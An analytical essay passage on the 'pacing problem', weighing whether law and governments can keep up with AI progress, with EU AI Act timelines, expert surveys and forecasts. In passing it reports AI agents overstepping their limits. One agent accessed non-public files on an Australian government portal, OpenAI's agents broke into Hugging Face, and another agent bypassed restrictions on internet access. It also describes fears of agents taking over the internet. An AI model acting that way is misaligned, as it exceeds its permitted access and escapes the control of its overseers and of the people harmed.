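Premise 4 holds that adaptation does not speed up as much as technological change, so governments could act faster than ever and still fall further behind. Von Neumann worried about this in 1955, and by then sociologists had been studying the problem for more than thirty years. If businesses adopt AI slowly, governments have longer to adapt to it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against premise 4 as well as premise 3.

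### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He thought that machines and other material things usually change first, and that the laws and customs for managing them change later. He tested the idea on industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through factories and railways in the late nineteenth century, but American courts still applied rules from the age of small workshops. Injured workers rarely won damages from their employers, so they and their families bore the losses. States began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws only in 1911, after a lag of about forty years.

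Law sometimes changes before technology does. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, which no carmaker knew how to do. The government later extended the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) focused on individuals rather than institutions, arguing that people become disoriented and even ill when too much changes in too short a time. Part of his evidence came from a scale that gives points for events such as a divorce or a new job. When Richard Rahe and colleagues tested the scale on about 2,500 American sailors, the correlation between points and later illness was only about 0.12, so the scale explained between 1 and 2% of the variation in illness. Few of the events on the scale had much to do with technology.

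In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises it, people can intervene early in a technology's life, before they know its effects, or wait until they know them, when the technology is entrenched and hard to change. A faster legislature would not escape this dilemma, because it would know less when it acted. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse.

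Legal scholars later gave the name "pacing problem" to the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Discussions of it often mix three claims: that law is slow, that the gap between law and technology is widening, and that the gap does harm. A legislature that always responds ten years late is slow, but the gap doesn't widen if technology changes at a steady pace. Premise 4 depends mainly on whether the gap is widening.

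### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a useful case because its dates are public and it covers the technology most writers name as a trigger. The table shows the Act's progress alongside the latest numbered generation of models from two leading companies.

| Date | Stage of the law | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes it | GPT-3 | none |
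| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | GPT-3.5 | none |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
| August 2024 | It enters into force | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | GPT-5 | Claude 5 |

Between the proposal and the start of enforcement, OpenAI released three new generations of models, counting GPT-3.5, and Anthropic released five. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement started. These counts are rough because companies choose their own version numbers. METR's time horizons also rose, by a factor of at least 270 between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later.

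The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have not taken effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some from August 2026 to December 2027 and the rest from August 2027 to August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. By August 2028, more than seven years will have passed since the law was proposed.

The EU's slowness had one advantage, because a law passed in 2022 might have been worse. The Commission's first draft contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared a week before the member states agreed their position, and negotiators still had time to write such rules. In a 2024 survey of European experts on AI policy, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), one expert thought the original approach had handled these models badly and the final one did better.

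Other parts of the Act soon began to look outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer before responding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this kind of progress may make thresholds based on training less effective. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new act of parliament, which is the kind of easy correction Collingridge wanted.

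In the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 81% of 22 experts expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The researchers had invited 203 people, so those who replied may have been unusually worried. One respondent objected that it is "not universally true" that regulation lags behind innovation. A technology-neutral law regulates what people do, whatever tool they use, so it can apply to an invention as soon as it appears.

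In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's 2016 privacy law to block ChatGPT four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, with new privacy notices and an age check. But the survey's respondents complained that ChatGPT still hardly complied with the privacy law and that authorities had not acted. They also thought enforcement would matter more than drafting. When asked what would keep the AI Act up to date, 84% rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Much of the lag may therefore occur after a law is passed.

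### Whether the gap is widening, and whether it does harm

If anything, European lawmaking has become faster. The privacy law took 52 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took 39. The Digital Omnibus took eight, but it postponed duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of leading AI models, in about nine months. Its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

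AI has sped up more than lawmaking has, so lawmaking is falling further behind what AI can do. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow nearly 50-fold in the 39 months that the AI Act took. If they double every four months, they grow about 860-fold.

Anthropic's requests to lawmakers have also gone out of date. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the company had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be open about risks. He thought these laws were no longer enough and wanted mandatory technical tests like those for aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him saying that AI moves at "a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, about seven months after Anthropic, one of its main corporate supporters, called for something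 stronger.

It is less clear whether the gap is widening for society as a whole. Laws have to deal with how people use AI, and firms' use of it has grown far more slowly than models' abilities. Lawmakers may therefore have much less to catch up with than an 860-fold increase suggests.

To show that a lag does harm, someone has to identify an injury that an earlier law would have prevented, as Ogburn could. An early law can also do harm. From 1865, British law required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle, and the rule obstructed the first cars until Parliament dropped it in 1896. But an expert in the European survey warned that if governments wait until everyone uses a technology, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change. Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies depends on how easily people can undo the mistake.

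### When nobody tells the government

A government cannot respond to an event it does not know about, however fast its legislature works. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal. The agent's developer learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes between delays in noticing a change, acting on it, and helping the people who lose out because of it. It proposes measuring each delay, for instance by recording how long reports take to arrive. In the Australian case, the developer found out after six to eleven weeks, and the government found out ten to forty days after that.

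Reporting deadlines can shorten only part of this delay. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. In July 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own systems about a week after it ended. Two cases can't establish how long detection usually takes, but they suggest that it depends partly on whether the victim is watching for incidents.

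This delay could grow as companies run more agents in more places. It could also shrink, because companies can use AI to search their records for unusual behaviour, and this monitoring would get faster as AI does.

### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates premise 4 with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. People would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. They would have walked on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours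 would have been far riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. They therefore offer another version in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, leaving them a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention.

The missile crisis does not fit this second version very well. Its length depended on the speed of ships, messages and human thought, which faster invention would not automatically increase. Some new weapons might leave leaders less time to react, but others, such as submarines that can survive a first strike, give them more. A tenfold rate of invention would more reliably bring crises closer together, so that leaders would face each new danger before they had learned from the last one.

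The thought experiment also assumes that new technology changes society as fast as people invent it. If adoption stays slow, people have more time to respond. Governments can also work in parallel, with separate committees for separate technologies, though this helps less when the decisions affect one another or need the same president's attention.

A smaller example supports MacAskill and Moorhouse better. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its public meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' notice of such meetings may have contributed to the delay. Fifteen days were about 4% of the 342 days that Moderna's vaccine took from genetic sequence to authorisation. If everything else had gone ten times as fast, the notice period would have been 31% of the total,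 an example of Amdahl's law.

People can also change such a rule. British regulators authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, eight days before the American meeting. Fixed delays support premise 4 only where governments can't remove them or choose not to.

### How fast governments can act

Governments moved quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. In the United States, Congress passed a spending package of about $2.2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Legislatures can therefore pass laws within weeks, but they usually take years because the parties involved disagree or other business seems more urgent.

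Acting quickly had drawbacks. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that the pandemic unemployment programmes lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud. The UK Parliament limited the Coronavirus Act to two years and provided for a vote on it every six months, which made mistakes easier to correct.

Governments also knew fairly well what to do in March 2020. They had closed schools and paid unemployment benefits before, and the daily death count persuaded most people that governments had to act. An intelligence explosion inside a few data centres might produce no similarly clear evidence until late, and officials would have to agree on measures nobody has tried.

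AI could speed up government. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI advisers that predict the effects of a policy, and AI negotiators that could look at both sides' secrets, produce an agreement and then delete everything else. They still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit the speed of good decisions.

Governments have started to try simpler uses of AI. British officials have tested a program that sorts the public's replies to consultations. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to draft and revise laws. It forecast that this would make lawmaking 70% faster, though the country has no elected parliament with full power to block a law.

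The AI Act suggests how much time AI could save a democracy in making law. Legal checks, translation, formal votes and publication took nearly eight months after negotiators reached their deal. If AI had cut that to one month, the whole process would have taken 32 months instead of 39. Most of the remaining time was spent getting 27 governments and a parliament to agree. AI might help them find compromises sooner, but voters may not accept a law that their representatives had no time to read.

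### Slowing the technology instead

People can also close the gap by slowing the technology. A group of biologists did this in 1974 by calling for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The halt held, and two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. But only a few laboratories could do this work, and most depended on public money.

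In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and no leading laboratory did. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them for safety would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

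By 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, and so had many people in the industry. In the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI. Amodei gave two reasons for going slower in his September essay. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

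His claim about the summer is stronger than the public evidence for it. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was slightly less than a doubling, and Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration. The Hugging Face attack is a better argument because it was a real failure of control and would justify caution at any speed of progress.

Laboratories did hold back some work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by late November it had released a version 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

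The US government declined to slow AI development. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that President Trump insisted in mid-September that he was not downplaying the risks. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. His administration says it wants America to keep leading the world in AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

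Others oppose a slowdown because it might harm competition. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown could entrench the largest laboratories just as many smaller firms are trying to catch up. Whether it would do so depends on its design. A limit on only the most capable models would let smaller firms catch up at first, but they would face the same limit once they reached it, with less money than the largest laboratories for audits and lawyers.

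### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. The text leaves open whether these measures will become law.

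The signing came eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which is fast for any government. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and sets no common testing method. It is also voluntary. In the European survey, 80% of the experts opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, and one complained that companies had broken a promise to give British testers early access to models.

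Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the other measures of those weeks. Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and he set up a task force that must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release. These steps show that a government can act within weeks when it does not have to compel anyone. They do little to show that it can adapt, since changing a word in official letters does not regulate anything.

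### Speed limits on self-improvement

Two months later both companies asked for more. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a federal law but still rejected a complete stop, because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model under his proposal. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next leading models, except for safety work.

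The waiting period would set a minimum length for each cycle of the feedback loop, and Ord's proof shows that such a minimum rules out infinite growth by a finite date. But if each generation doubled capability, capability could still grow about 17-fold a year with 90 days between generations, and nearly 70-fold with 60. A company could also keep using its older models during the wait, or divide one large step into several too small to count as "much more capable". The rule would give evaluators time to examine each model, which may be its main value, but it would not slow AI to the speed of legislation.

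Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable for a race between companies, but six weeks is very little help to a parliament that needs 39 months to pass a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

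In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for doing too little. The company says it leads by example so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that its lead also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that the practices they would copy are "woefully inadequate".

On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. They wrote that even in a perfectly aligned system, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Vinge's idea of a limit to prediction, but they propose not crossing that limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal would require companies to put safeguards in place before each increase in AI's abilities.

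Such a limit needs an agreed measure of how capable AI is. OpenAI had suggested one for pacing, a score for how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Outsiders could check this fairly easily, but the score would not include gains from later training in reasoning, which account for much of the recent progress.

Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support, so even a plan to give lawmakers more time requires lawmakers to act. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November elections have made a safety law more likely. The bills furthest along cover exports of chips and other advanced technology, and in late November lawmakers were negotiating to attach them to a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year.

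## Surveys and forecasts

Nobody can measure in advance how likely an intelligence explosion is or when it might start, so researchers have asked people who work on AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the best-known answers, from a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

Some respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, 12% chose "quite likely" (81–100%), 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely" (0–20%). In total, 29% considered the argument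 likely to be correct and half considered it unlikely.

The research group AI Impacts repeated the question with authors from the same two conferences in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the split was 7, 26, 21, 26 and 20%. The share answering "likely" or "quite likely" had risen from 29% to 33%, but with samples this small, chance could easily explain the difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked the question again and invited authors from six publication venues.

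The table's other questions are about what happens after "high-level machine intelligence", which the surveys define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers to the question about the argument | 232 | 386 | 299 |
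| Median answer to that question | about even | about even | about even |
| Chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of machines vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, but their views on what would follow it hardly changed. They probably based those views on general arguments about feedback, and a better chatbot is little evidence for or against those arguments.

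The answers also fit together fairly well. If the chance of a dramatic speed-up were the same every year, a 20% chance within two years would imply a 43% chance within five, just inside the "about even" range, which starts at 41%. An 80% chance within thirty years would imply a 24% chance within five, which is below that range.

The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who agreed that AI would speed up research but doubted that it could do so tenfold might not know whether to call the argument "broadly correct". The argument is about technological progress in general, so a researcher who expected an explosion in AI but slow progress in medicine and energy could reasonably have called it unlikely. Respondents were not asked whether society would keep up, so their answers provide no evidence on premise 4.

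### When AI researchers expect machines to do their work

The 2016 respondents expected AI to master their own job much later than truck driving or surgery. Their median estimates, which varied with where they had studied, were 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 31 to 46 years for surgeons, and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. In 2023, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers.

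By contrast, Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and leads a quarter of its research and development. These reports fit this view better, though neither figure shows that AI can replace a researcher.

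The rate-of-change argument depends heavily on whether AI research is automated before or after other work. If it is automated last, people will have had decades to get used to machines in every other job before AI systems start improving AI. If it is automated first, an intelligence explosion could begin while most workplaces look much as they do now.

### How much the wording changes the dates

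In the 2023 survey, some researchers forecast when machines would outperform people at every task, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much, and the gap also appeared in both earlier surveys.

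A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some people estimated the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and others estimated the chance by a given year. The first method gave an estimate of 17 years and the second gave 34. The published date averages the two, so its precision is misleading.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In 2016 the forecast was 30 years among researchers whose first degree was from Asia and 74 years among those whose first degree was from North America. Respondents to an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gave even odds of human-level machines by about 2040 to 2050. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial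 general intelligence, whose participants had chosen to work on that goal. In his own broader survey, the median date was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

### Forecasts that have come due

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and some of those dates have now passed.

| Milestone | Date with even odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals, though not in that event |
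| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Robots were still far slower in 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | about 2024 | AI did this by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | about 2026 | AI did this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | about 2050 | An AI system beat the best human score in 2025 |

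The last row refers to DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, according to its developer. The best human score was 90. Researchers' forecast for mathematics was about 25 years too late, but they were too optimistic about laundry. These errors may bear on premises 2 and 3, because AI research is much closer to mathematics than to housework, while many changes to bodies and economies need physical work.

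Forecasting panels underestimated progress in mathematics too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6% on average. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025.

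People who expect rapid progress did better over one year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Their success counts somewhat in favour of their longer forecast. But anyone could have got the benchmarks about right by extending the trend for another year, and a one-year benchmark forecast is a poor test of a claim about every task people do.

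### The older predictions

Individual writers who predicted a date for superhuman machines have mostly erred in the other direction.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: computers with the power of a human brain for $10 million by 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030 | Hardware met his estimate early, without a human-level mind |
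| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Missed for 2023; still open for 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Still open |

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the brain's power at about ten trillion calculations a second. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do that many. He was right about hardware, but machines with that much power did not have human-level intelligence, so a forecast of computing power should not be treated as a forecast of intelligence.

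Kurzweil's two main dates have not arrived, but the dates of some of his other predictions have. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers judge 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true and two-thirds false or weakly false. This record is a reason to doubt his date of 2045, though many of the predictions concerned gadgets and habits rather than machine intelligence.

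Company leaders now give much closer dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and reports Musk's forecast of AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. The later of Amodei's dates has not yet passed, but Musk's has, and AI agents still needed human help with many research tasks in September 2026.

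Forecasts of AI have not always been too early. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in which most participants thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, and they were right. Müller and Bostrom mention that people tend to predict AI is about 25 years away, whenever they are asked. Surveys of AI researchers fit that pattern badly, because their forecasts fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

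### Current forecasts of different events

Headlines often set these dates side by side as though they were rival answers to one question.

| Forecast | Event | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI better than the best human programmers | March 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Participants in the survey about 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | 2030 |
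| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050, if before 2100 |

Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each of these questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The weaker milestone requires one system to pass several tests, including playing a video game from 1984. The stronger one adds a long conversation test and the assembly of a model car. A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to run a research programme.

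The Forecasting Research Institute sets a harder standard. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the institute's expert panel has to agree that it does. The median panellist gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The 2050 date applies only if it happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

The date in *AI 2027* comes from a scenario that its authors considered especially likely, but their median dates were later. An automated programmer is also the event closest to premise 1, and it could arrive decades before machines do every job. The early and late dates in the table can therefore all be right, though none of them is a forecast of a singularity.

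Part of the remaining disagreement comes from a lack of data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Company staff see more, but they may also gain from excitement about AI, including the executives who told the public in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

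### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published the most prominent recent assessment on 28 September. The 22 co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. But they give no probability for an intelligence explosion, and they accept that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one.

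Some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. This result does not depend on the fastest trend. If METR's 50% time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach about ten months of full-time work by mid-2028 if it doubles every four months, or about six weeks if it doubles every seven.

They calculate that after full automation, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the returns to research stayed at recent estimates and nothing else slowed it down. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assumes that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

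That calculation uses a $\lambda$ of 1.4, although duplicated work should keep it at 1 or below. With the same $r$, a $\lambda$ of 1 lengthens the year and a half to almost two years, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 lengthens it to almost four. Progress would still accelerate with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, but governments would have more than twice as long to respond.

The paper shows that the idea of an explosion has support among senior researchers at universities and competing companies. It doesn't measure how common that support is, since people who thought an explosion impossible were unlikely to sign it. The co-authors also distinguish superhuman AI from faster technological progress, which the surveys combined. They write that even AI that is superhuman in general may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

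### Nobody here compared the triggers

None of these surveys asked people to compare AI with brain-computer interfaces, embryo selection, networks or nanotechnology as the cause of a singularity. Müller and Bostrom came closest by asking which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, with whole brain emulation as one of the options. None of the most-cited AI researchers chose it, but nearly half of the people from the conference on general intelligence did. The question covered only ways of building a machine mind, so it left out every route that improves human minds.

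Surveys about AI alone can't show that AI is a likelier trigger than the other technologies. A geneticist who gave AI an even chance of setting off an explosion might give embryo selection 1% or 60%, and the survey wouldn't show which. A useful survey would define one outcome, such as research becoming ten times as productive within five years, and have respondents estimate the chance that each technology causes it by 2050. It would need neuroscientists, geneticists and chemists as well as AI researchers, and it should report each group's answers separately, because each group knows the obstacles in its own field best. Such knowledge can also mislead, as with the AI researchers who expected machines to take their own jobs almost last.
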